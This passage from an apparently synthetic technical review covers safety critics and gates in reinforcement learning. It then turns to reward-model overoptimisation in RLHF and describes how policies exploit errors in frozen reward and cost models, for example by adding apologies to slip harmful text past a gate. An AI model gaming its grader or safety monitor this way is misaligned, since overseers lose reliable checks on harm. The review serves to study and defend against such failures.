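Even with plenty of failures in its data, a co-trained critic lags slightly behind the policy it gates. Lipton and colleagues add a term for this lag to their error bound in an appendix. Their fear model learns from the states one policy visited, then influences a new policy that visits different states. The term depends on how much the two sets of visits differ, so it disappears only when the updates stop changing where the robot goes.

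The task policy has the opposite problem, because the gate is part of its environment and keeps changing. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that Recovery RL updates its critic after every step, so the effect of a proposed action can change even within an episode. They note that policy learning is hard to analyse in these conditions. Their theoretical argument, like the convergence result of Oh and colleagues, assumes a fixed gate, whereas Recovery RL's gate changes as its critic is updated.

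Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and the estimated risk of a tug alternates between 0.19 and 0.21. The tug earns 1 when the gate allows it and 0 when the gate blocks it. If the gate allowed it in 60% of the stored records, the task policy learns that a tug is worth 0.6, which is wrong whether the gate now allows the tug or blocks it. The critic's records, which list the executed actions, don't go out of date this way. Methods that train the task policy only on fresh runs, as FAITH does, mostly avoid the problem.

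The disruption can be temporary. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the reward recovered as the policy adapted to a new shield.

A change that loosens the gate is more worrying than one that tightens it. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. If a policy has proposed unsafe tugs for weeks because the gate always replaced them, a small drop in the critic's estimate is enough to let one reach the motors.

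Depending on a recovery policy is also a problem when that policy sometimes fails. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes this on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, where the recovery policy succeeded only 70 to 91% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% on two other robots. The task policy kept returning to unsafe states, recovery kept failing, and the task policy never learned to avoid those states. Methods that relied on recovery this way fell tens of thousands of times. Plain PPO also failed on Ant, so unreliable recovery probably wasn't the only difficulty.

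Finally, each update makes earlier tests of the gate less relevant. If engineers try 3,000 actions that the gate accepts and none leads to a failure, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such actions is dangerous. That figure applies only to the versions of the critic and policy they tested, so after the next round of training they have to test again or rely on an old result.

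The robot's ordinary records can't fully replace those tests, because the robot's own decisions produced those records. D'Amour (2025) calls this the selective labels problem in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*.

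## How can a frozen critic be used safely for longer?

Engineers can change how much the gate relies on a frozen critic without changing the critic's parameters. The gate can reject actions unlike the critic's training data, add a margin for error, or track the risk already accumulated during a run. Engineers can also test the current policy directly, without assuming that the critic is right. Each measure helps with only some causes of error.

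### Rejecting what the critic doesn't know

Disagreement within an ensemble of critics can show that their estimates are unreliable. In the cart-pole task, for example, the estimates differed widely just before a typical failure. A gate can use the highest estimate, or block any action if its estimates are too far apart.

Using several critics helps with missing coverage, but not when the true risk has changed along with the policy. Five critics trained when the robot cut 10% of its corners would all put the risk of the first cut at 7.4%. They would still agree on 7.4% once the robot cut every corner and the true risk was 33.5%.

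An experiment in *BCPPO* (2026) tested whether disagreement between critics reveals missing data. One ensemble of cost critics learned from data with a deliberate gap, and another learned from the same amount of data without the gap. Disagreement was higher on a state from the gap than on a familiar state 75% of the time in the first ensemble and 59% of the time in the second, compared with 50% by chance. But removing the data hardly changed how well disagreement tracked the critics' errors. One reason is that all the critics learned from targets with the same bias.

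An alarm alone doesn't give the robot anything safe to do. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, therefore built a filter, UNISafe, that treats unfamiliar situations as failures and learns to steer away from them. Like LatentCBF, it works inside a world model that predicts compressed camera images. In one of their examples, a simulated car drives into a region missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car jumps back to a safe place. The predicted state looks familiar, so UNISafe checks the current state and the action together:

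1. Each network in an ensemble predicts the next compressed state as a bell curve.
2. The program measures the spread of all the curves pooled together and subtracts their average individual spread. If every network predicts the same wide curve, the outcome is noisy but the uncertainty u is zero. If each predicts a different narrow curve, u is high.
3. Held-out runs set a limit on u. For each run, the program finds a level that most of its u values stay below. With 99 runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest of these levels.
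4. The filter's safety margin becomes min{h, κ · (limit − u)}, where h measures the distance from known failures and κ is a scaling factor. Exceeding the limit now counts as a failure, just like toppling a block.

The filter then learns a policy-independent critic from this margin. It can block a familiar action that would force the robot to take an unfamiliar one later.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. Each row of the table covers 1,000 starting positions.

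| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that covered only known failures, but a fifth of its attempts still failed. It also intervened about five times as often as that filter. Separating uncertainty caused by noise from uncertainty caused by limited data mattered mainly for finishing the task.

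The limit on u has to be set carefully. In a simple driving task, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated limit, but only 43% after the researchers loosened it by 0.3. Calibration uses familiar runs, so it can keep false alarms on those runs rare, but it can't show what share of unfamiliar actions the filter catches. Seo and colleagues add that a prediction can be wrong even where the data look familiar.

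The task policy in the block test was fixed, and the training data came from its own runs. If the policy had kept learning, it would probably have proposed more unfamiliar actions, and UNISafe would have blocked many of them. Blocking unfamiliar actions can keep a frozen critic usable by holding the policy close to old data, but it also limits what the policy can learn.

### Errors that every critic shares

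The networks in an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict from camera images how a simulated pusher would move a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery partway through a run, the error in the block's predicted position rose 2.8-fold, but disagreement between the networks fell by 23%. A disagreement alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

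The three networks received the pusher's speed as a number, but made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which is where the effect of a slippery floor appears. Because all three had this weakness, Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied ensemble to solve the problem. Comparing each prediction with the next image worked better, because the prediction error doubled on the slippery floor. This comparison comes one step too late to block the action that led to the error, but it can still reveal that the physics has changed.

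Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics for language models that grade answers, and it applies equally to risk estimates. Suppose each of J critics has an error made up of a shared part c and an independent part u. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

Disagreement among the critics doesn't depend on c, the error they share. If the shared error is typically 10 percentage points and each critic's independent error is typically 5, the average of five critics is typically off by 10.2 points, and the average of 100 critics by 10.0.

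No calculation on the critics' estimates alone can reveal the error they share. If every critic estimates an action's risk at 5%, the true risk might be 5%, or it might be 30% with every critic 25 points too low. Distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence, such as the result of trying the action, or an assumption about the critics' errors.

An ensemble also protects less well against exploitation when its critics share errors. Suppose two critics each miss 5% of dangerous actions, and the gate passes an action only if both accept it. Only 0.25% of dangerous actions get through if the critics' errors are independent, but 5% do if both miss the same actions, and reward can then make those actions more common. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper bound on how far the winning score in a search can exceed the true value. The part of the bound that depends on the search grows with √(log K),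 where K is the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises it by 73%.

### Margins from held-out data

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin. Suppose a model predicts how close a robot will come to a wall, and engineers compare its predictions with 99 held-out runs. If the 95th smallest error is 12 centimetres, the error on a new run has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 12 centimetres. This holds for any model, though a poor one will need a wide margin.

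The held-out runs and the new run must be exchangeable, meaning their joint probability wouldn't change if their order were shuffled. Independent runs of the same policy in the same environment meet this condition.

The errors also have to be measurable. Engineers can measure a robot's distance from a wall afterwards, but they can't observe an action's true probability of failure from a single run. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies its margin to predicted positions instead of to a critic's risk estimates.

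Their model of the physics adds up the outputs of several fixed networks, each with its own weight. The robot recalculates the weights from its recent movements, so the model can adjust to a slippery floor without retraining the networks. When the robot is near a hazard, the shield samples several actions from the task policy and gives each a score:

score = predicted safety margin − 2 · L · Γ

Here Γ is the conformal error margin, and L is how quickly safety can change with position. The factor of 2 allows for errors about both the robot and its surroundings. If L is 1 and Γ is 0.1, an action with a predicted clearance of 0.3 metres scores 0.1 and passes. If several bad predictions raise Γ to 0.2, the same action scores −0.1 and the shield rejects it. If no action scores above zero, the shield picks the one with the highest score.

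Kwon and colleagues aim for a 2% rate of errors larger than Γ. If that rate holds and a safe action is always available, violations occur in at most 2% of steps in the long run. This allows 20 violations in a 1,000-step episode, which may be tolerable if a violation means brushing a marked zone, but not if it means falling over. The theorem also assumes the margin is valid. Adjusting Γ can keep the *average* error rate near 2%, but errors may still cluster when the policy tries something new.

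The physics networks learned from 1,000 episodes of an already trained policy and stayed fixed while new task policies trained for two million steps. In simulated driving tasks, the shield reduced violations compared with established methods, and it worked best with a safety term in the training objective. This is encouraging for frozen physics models but weaker evidence about frozen critics, because the shield predicts only one or two steps ahead and can't detect that a car is already going too fast to stop.

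### When the policy leaves the calibration data

A policy update can break exchangeability by changing which states the policy visits or how other people or machines react to it. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car had to keep clear of a circle around the pedestrian's predicted position, and the circle was supposed to contain the pedestrian in at least 90% of runs.

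When the researchers calibrated the circle only once, that share fell to near zero. Even when they recalibrated it after each policy update, the share fell to near zero in the early rounds, because each circle suited the previous policy. It recovered only when the policy stopped changing much.

Their own method collects 1,000 runs with the current policy, recalculates the radius, and then adds an allowance for the next update:

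next radius = calibrated radius + β · (largest change in the car's commands)

β limits how strongly the car's commands can affect the pedestrian's path. If β is 2 and no command changes by more than 0.05, the radius grows by 0.1. With this allowance, the share stayed at the 90% target. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) makes a similar correction to the error threshold of controllers based on control barrier functions.

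In a second simulation, in which a quadcopter flew among five others, there were no collisions even with one-time calibration. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions, so Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues think policy updates barely changed their behaviour.

Another approach is to limit how far the new policy can depart from one that engineers already trust. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) uses the trusted policy's records to set that limit. Suppose a robot passed 1,000 corners, cut 100 of them and fell on four of those 100. If a new policy would cut 50% of corners instead of 10%, each recorded cut counts five times, so the estimated risk per corner is 5 × 4/1,000, or 2%. The method caps this ratio of new to old probabilities, which is five here. It starts with cautious policies and allows bolder ones only while the estimated risk stays acceptable.

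Starting from the cautious end reduces a selection bias. If engineers estimate the risk of many policies and pick the boldest that looks safe, they will probably pick one whose risk the data understate. The guarantee from Prinster and colleagues accounts for this bias. Their method suits single decisions best, and they tested it on tasks such as answering medical questions and designing biological molecules. Over a long robot run, the probability ratios multiply and can quickly become unusable.

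### A frozen critic that uses recent history

A critic with frozen parameters can still change its estimate for the same state and action as the robot's recent history changes, if that history is one of its inputs. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) built a shield with such a critic for policies that adapt to new tasks using a record of earlier episodes.

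An encoder compresses the record of states, actions, rewards and costs. An ensemble of critics then predicts the future cost after each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest prediction. The action's margin is the remaining cost budget minus this prediction. The shield makes actions with a negative margin less likely rather than blocking them. An action predicted to exceed the budget by 1 unit gets 37% of the weight of one within the budget, and an action predicted to exceed it by 3 units gets 5%.

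The shielded policy was compared with the same kind of policy without a shield on 100 test tasks in each of five simulated environments. In a small grid world with hidden obstacles, the shield lowered the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised the reward from 0.62 to 0.90. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, it lowered the cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the reward by 31%. For a two-legged runner, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the reward fell by 39%. The runner's model had the largest prediction errors, which may have made the shield too cautious.

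The history takes time to build up. In two navigation tasks, the shielded robots were less safe than the unshielded ones at first and became safer only in the second or third episode. A real robot could do damage during those early episodes.

The proof shows that one action can't reduce the estimated margin by more than two error terms, one for the critic and one for the prediction of the next state. Kwon and colleagues state that this doesn't guarantee safety over a whole run, partly because the shield can still select an action that is predicted to exceed the budget.

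The policy's parameters were frozen too, so these experiments test new tasks, not continued training. In principle, history could also help when the true risk changes with the policy. If the record contains ten recent cuts, a critic trained on both cautious and bold robots might raise its estimate for the next one. This is an inference, and the method would work only for habits similar to those in the critic's training data.

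### A risk budget for the whole run

A limit on each action allows small risks to add up, as they did at the ten corners. A risk budget prevents this by keeping a running total of the risk and blocking any action that would take it over a set limit. With a budget of 10%, the first two cuts use 4% each. Only 2% is left, so the gate blocks the third cut. The robot's chance of falling is then 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%.

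*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) turns this idea into a learning algorithm. Its policy-independent critic estimates the lowest future cost still achievable after an action. The task policy proposes actions and gives each a budget allowance, which must be at least the critic's estimate. If the average allowance exceeds the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the safest action just often enough to bring the average back within the budget.

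At the third corner, ProSh can therefore be less strict than a simple block. The robot has 2% of its risk budget left and cutting the corner carries a 4% chance of a fall, so the shield can let it cut half the time. After that the budget is zero, and the robot goes round every remaining corner. The total chance of a fall is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.98, or 9.7%.

This doesn't solve the problem of the two rooms, each with a safe door and a bad one. ProSh would give each room the full 50% allowance, so the robot could take the bad door half the time in each. A policy that always takes the bad door in one room and never in the other is also within the limit, but ProSh would change it. The proof that ProSh can find the best permitted policy doesn't apply here, because it covers only environments without random outcomes.

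The safety bound does cover random outcomes, and it holds for every task policy:

expected cost ≤ initial budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. With γ at 0.99, an error of one percentage point adds 200 points to the bound, which then no longer limits the probability of failure. To keep the extra term within one point, the critic must be accurate to within 0.005 points for every state and action.

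The critic's accuracy matters a lot. For example, if it rates each cut at 1% when the true risk is 4%, a budget of 10% allows all ten cuts, and the robot falls in 33.5% of attempts. The budget limits how much small risks can add up, and the policy-independent critic keeps the true risk from shifting with the policy. Neither protects against missing coverage or a policy that learns to exploit the critic's errors.

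The full version of *ProSh* (2025) tests the method in six simulated environments with three seeds each. Two running robots stayed within their cost limits throughout training. In the navigation tasks the results were less clean, with early violations in some and costs close to the limit in others, but ProSh was generally safer than the other methods that also earned a good reward. The critic kept learning in all of these experiments. The algorithm also permits a pre-computed critic, but the experiments don't test one. (The formula printed for the implementation takes the smaller of the stated risk and the critic's estimate, where the definition takes the larger. Taken literally, it would let the policy understate its risk.)

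### Auditing the current policy

An audit measures how often the current policy fails with the gate in place. Engineers pause training, run the policy in n independent episodes and count the failures. They don't have to know whether a failure came from changed risk, missing coverage or exploitation.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

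p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 episodes without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without a failure, or about 470 if one failure occurs.

The episodes must represent the conditions of use. Three hundred attempts with the same carton in the same position provide little evidence about other cartons. A later policy also needs new evidence, even if the critic hasn't changed. After a tiny update, engineers could instead add the largest possible change in the failure rate to the old bound, but the known limits on that change are too loose to be useful for ordinary training steps.

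Repeated audits create their own selection problem. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 episodes without a failure. If engineers audit 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Keeping the chance of any wrong pass below 5% across all 20 audits requires about 600 episodes per audit.

The car and pedestrian study comes closest to this in practice, with 1,000 new runs after every policy update. That is quick in a simulator. On a real robot arm, 300 episodes at two minutes each take ten hours, so engineers would probably audit only the policy versions they intend to use.

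### Why fewer blocked actions can be bad news

The rate of blocked actions is easy to record but hard to interpret. Suppose the gate blocks 190 of every 1,000 proposals at the start of training and 19 at the end. The log would look the same whether the policy now makes only 20 dangerous proposals per 1,000 and the gate misses one, or still makes 200 and the gate misses 181.

A rise in the intervention rate is also ambiguous, because the policy may be choosing riskier actions or may have found safe ones that the critic doesn't recognise. The rate also depends on what counts as an intervention. Kwon and colleagues report that their shield was triggered in 7 to 29% of steps, depending on the task, but this includes every step where the robot came close enough to a hazard for a full check, whether or not the shield then rejected the action.

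One recommendation is to report trigger rates together with failure cases, to help reveal when a shield is operating outside its reliable range. Replaying a sample of *accepted* actions in a simulator would also show what share of them are dangerous. If that share is larger than at the start of training, the critic is missing more dangerous actions, regardless of how the blocking rate has changed.

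### When to retrain the critic

The studies here don't test rules for deciding when a frozen critic needs retraining. The triggers in this table are inferences from their results.

| Observation | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The floor, load, sensors or definition of failure has changed | The critic describes a different system | Retrain before the robot runs again |
| Prediction errors stay well above their level in held-out runs | The physics has changed unnoticed | Stop, find the change and retrain |
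| Many more runs contain unfamiliar actions | The policy has left the critic's coverage | Collect data on those actions and retrain |
| Simulator tests show that accepted actions are often too risky | The risk has changed with the policy, or the policy is exploiting errors | Retrain on runs from the current policy |
| An audit fails to show an acceptable failure rate | Any of the above | Return to the last version that passed |
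| The blocking rate rises or falls sharply | Unclear | Run an audit first |

Held-out data can help engineers set the alarm levels. If a detector flags 5% of familiar runs, engineers should expect about 10 flags in 200 runs. A count of 12 could easily be chance, but 25 would be very unlikely unless something had changed.

The cause also determines which data the critic needs. More runs from the old policy won't correct an estimate that depends on how the new policy behaves. If the problem is a shared blind spot, as with the slippery floor, more data may not help until engineers give the critic an input that reveals the change, or a design that uses it.

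## Does the same drift occur in language models?

Engineers who train language models also have to decide whether to freeze a learned scoring model or keep retraining it. Several groups have found that when it stays frozen, the language model's answers improve at first, but can get worse if training goes on long enough, even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

### Scores for text

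In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices. Under the usual formula, the probability that people prefer the first response is

1 / (1 + exp(second score − first score))

so a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. The language model, which is the policy here, then writes new responses and learns to raise their scores. A penalty on the KL divergence from the initial policy usually discourages it from changing too much. A model of harm, called a cost model, also learns from people's labels, but gives higher scores to more harmful responses.

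Missing coverage is a problem in language models too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimisation can lead the policy to responses that were rare or absent in the original comparisons.

The drift in true risk mostly disappears, though, because a reward model usually scores a finished response, whose quality doesn't depend on which policy wrote it. The drift returns if the model scores unfinished responses. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, train a model to predict whether a half-written solution will end in a correct answer. If a weak policy would complete it correctly 20% of the time and a stronger one 60%, the same half-written solution has a different true value under each policy. The researchers therefore keep updating the model on the policy's recent work.

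RLHF also puts the score directly into the objective instead of comparing it with a threshold. Harm is harder to observe, too. A program can detect a toppled carton, but nobody follows the dangerous medical advice a language model gives in training, so there is no injury to detect. The cost model learns from labellers' opinions of the text, and if they miss the danger, no accident will reveal the mistake.

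### The gold and proxy experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more quality judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgement. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against a frozen proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' responses.

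They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rises, peaks and falls. The best-of-n peak is at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

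Larger proxies and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL penalty stopped the policy sooner, much as ending training early would, but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy.

Well-behaved random errors in the proxy would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but would not make it fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data. Selection of the proxy's errors could also have contributed, as in most of the robot experiments. The gold model stands in for human labelers, so the experiment leaves out any errors that people make when they label responses.

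### What more data buys

Quality also rises and then falls without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve used for reinforcement learning to methods that train the policy directly on preferences, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgments.

The 2022 experiment left the effect of the amount of data unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also prove a limit on the true gain:

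gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, then 300,000 comparisons allow a divergence of about 8.7 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), and doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats.

The best gain in their experiments grew roughly with √(log M), as the theory predicts. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but for the two larger ones √(log M) fitted better. On this evidence, a frozen model can support more optimisation if it starts with more data, but the returns diminish quickly.

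The proof explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. Its ideal proxy gives the best estimate of each response's true reward that the data allow, and optimising harder against such estimates never lowers the expected true reward. A fall requires a proxy whose estimates are worse than the data allow, as those of real networks are. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy, and they leave policy training and data collected during it to future work.

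Ordinary accuracy tests still don't reliably predict how well a reward model will work when a policy trains against it. Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that these models beat answer-only models on validation tasks, but that their advantage shrinks and often reverses during policy training.

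### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, retrained both a reward model and a cost model between rounds. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and ran three rounds:

1. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model with prompts meant to draw out harmful responses, a practice known as red-teaming, and added the successful ones to the prompt set.
2. The current model wrote several responses to each prompt.
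3. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe or harmful across 14 categories, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness.
4. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.
5. The policy trained to raise the reward while keeping the cost within a limit.

On the evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human raters judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. They also found the final model more helpful than the original.

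It is impossible to tell how much of this came from retraining the cost model, because each round also brought new prompts, a new reward model and more policy training, and there was no comparison with a cost model frozen after the first round. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe from harmful responses was 95.6% in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. It still made many errors after retraining, though the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean it got worse, because each round had its own data and the later rounds included red-team prompts.

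Dai and colleagues used the cost model to limit the average cost of responses, rather than as a gate that blocks every response with a cost above 0. Their original goal was for each response to have a cost of at most 0, but they replaced it with a limit on the average because it was too hard to enforce. Suppose the limit is 0, nine responses have a cost of −1, and the tenth has a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, which satisfies the limit, although a gate would have blocked the tenth response.

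Training lowers the weight on the cost when the average cost looks safe. If the policy finds harmful responses that the cost model rates at −1, they pull the average down, and training then puts less weight on avoiding harm.

A later paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), tightened the limit by requiring the constraint to hold with high probability. In its experiments, though, a response counts as harmful if the trained cost model scores it above 0. Such a test can allow for an unlucky sample of responses, but not for harm that the cost model misses.

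### New data, combined models or a fresh start?

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, separately tested the factors that Safe RLHF had combined. A gold model with 7 billion parameters again provided labels in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new reward model learned from the labels, and a policy was then trained against that reward model. Most versions were run with eight random seeds.

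| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Newest round, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything worked best |
| Reward model | Latest model, average or lowest score across rounds, or averaged parameters | Combining small models helped little, but larger ones benefited more |
| Policy's starting point | Initial policy, previous policy, or a blend | The initial policy was most reliable |

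One comparison in this experiment is especially useful. When the reward model used only the newest data and the policy restarted from the initial one, the fourth round had the same amount of data and the same starting point as the first. It still did much better. In the first round the gold score dropped below zero at a KL divergence beyond about 200 nats, and in the fourth it stayed positive. The main difference was that the responses came from a policy that had already trained against a reward model. So fresh data from the optimised policy helps even without more of it, and keeping the old data as well helps further. (This version had only four seeds.)

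Restarting mattered because some policies couldn't recover. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a new reward model each time. The policy's responses had become so uniform that training had little to work with. Blending the old and initial policies steadily improved results on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

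These results are less rosy than a formula from 2022. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had estimated what k rounds of retraining would do if every round were as productive as the first:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

After k rounds, the peak of this curve is k times as far away and k times as high, so four rounds should quadruple the best gain. They warned that the formula must break down at some point. Wolf and colleagues found that gains shrank after three rounds. The formula describes the version in which the policy continues from one round to the next, and that version did worst. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds whatever choices Wolf and colleagues made.

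New data may also correct a reward model only on cases similar to that data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose reward models learned from successive batches of preferences. Training on each new batch improved accuracy on that batch but did little for accuracy on earlier ones.

### When retraining preserves the error

Retraining can also feed the problem it is meant to fix, because the policy decides which responses the reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, compare ordinary training, which treats the current reward model as fixed, with a policy that takes its effect on the next reward model into account. They show that the second policy would maximise the current score plus a correction. In a simplified form, the correction is

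−(estimated score − true value) · (sensitivity of the score)²

A correction term, which ordinary training omits, makes training favor overrated responses less and underrated ones more. A response's true value is unknown in practice, so the usable version of the term is based on how the response's score recently changed. If the latest retraining lowered the score, the response was probably overrated and gets a penalty.

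Correct labels should remove the overrating, and often do. In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. The main simulation also kept only the latest 50 samples, which is close to using only the newest data, an approach Wolf and colleagues found worse than keeping all of it.

They then tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B, with another language model judging answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the correction that is usable in practice beat ordinary retraining 242 to 201, or 55% of the time. A version that consulted the source of the true preferences won 63% of the time, but real training rarely has access to that source. Neither test included a frozen reward model, so the results don't show that retraining was worse than freezing.

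Other recent work supports updating, with conditions. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trained language-model agents with a critic that writes advice on failed attempts. On a simulated shopping task, a frozen critic did well early on, but one that kept learning overtook it. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) reports that earlier methods that update continuously "tank" after some number of batches. A small change to the policy's update rule prevented this in its experiments, so how often the reward model learned wasn't the only cause.

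### What carries over to a gate

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained on that score gains by apologising more. Suppose a cost model similarly rates apologetic responses as less harmful. If it is used as a gate, a response that already passes gains nothing from an added apology. A harmful response that would otherwise be blocked gains a great deal, provided that another reward favours its content. With a gate, the policy therefore gains by exploiting errors near the threshold, whereas with a reward to maximise, it gains from any error that raises the score.

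The gap between gold and proxy scores doesn't determine the rate of false acceptances. If a response has a true cost of −6 and the cost model estimates −10, the error is 4 points but the gate's decision is still right. If the true cost is 0.1 and the estimate is −0.1, the error is only 0.2 points but the gate accepts a harmful response. Average accuracy is not much help in estimating that rate either. If 2.45% of responses are harmful, a cost model that labels every response safe is right 97.55% of the time and misses every harmful one.

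The lesson about data applies best to safety critics. A critic that has missed some actions needs examples from the policy that now proposes them, and should keep its old examples. Restarting the policy is harder to copy. It takes only computing time in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to repeat its clumsy early training. The experiments on finished responses also can't show how quickly a policy-conditioned critic goes out of date, because the policy's later behavior doesn't change the quality of those responses.

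Blocked text is much easier to check than a robot's blocked action, because the response still exists and people can read it to decide whether the gate was right. Engineers can therefore use a text gate's ordinary records to correct its false rejections. They can also collect harmful examples through red-teaming without anyone acting on them.

This also means the missing experiment would take fairly few resources. Researchers could freeze a cost model, use it only to block a language model's responses, and train the language model on a separate helpfulness reward. People would label a random sample of the accepted responses at the start and end of training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in harmful responses from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 labels at each stage. Wachi and colleagues ran similar tests with a filter and best-of-n sampling, but they did not train a policy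 during those tests.
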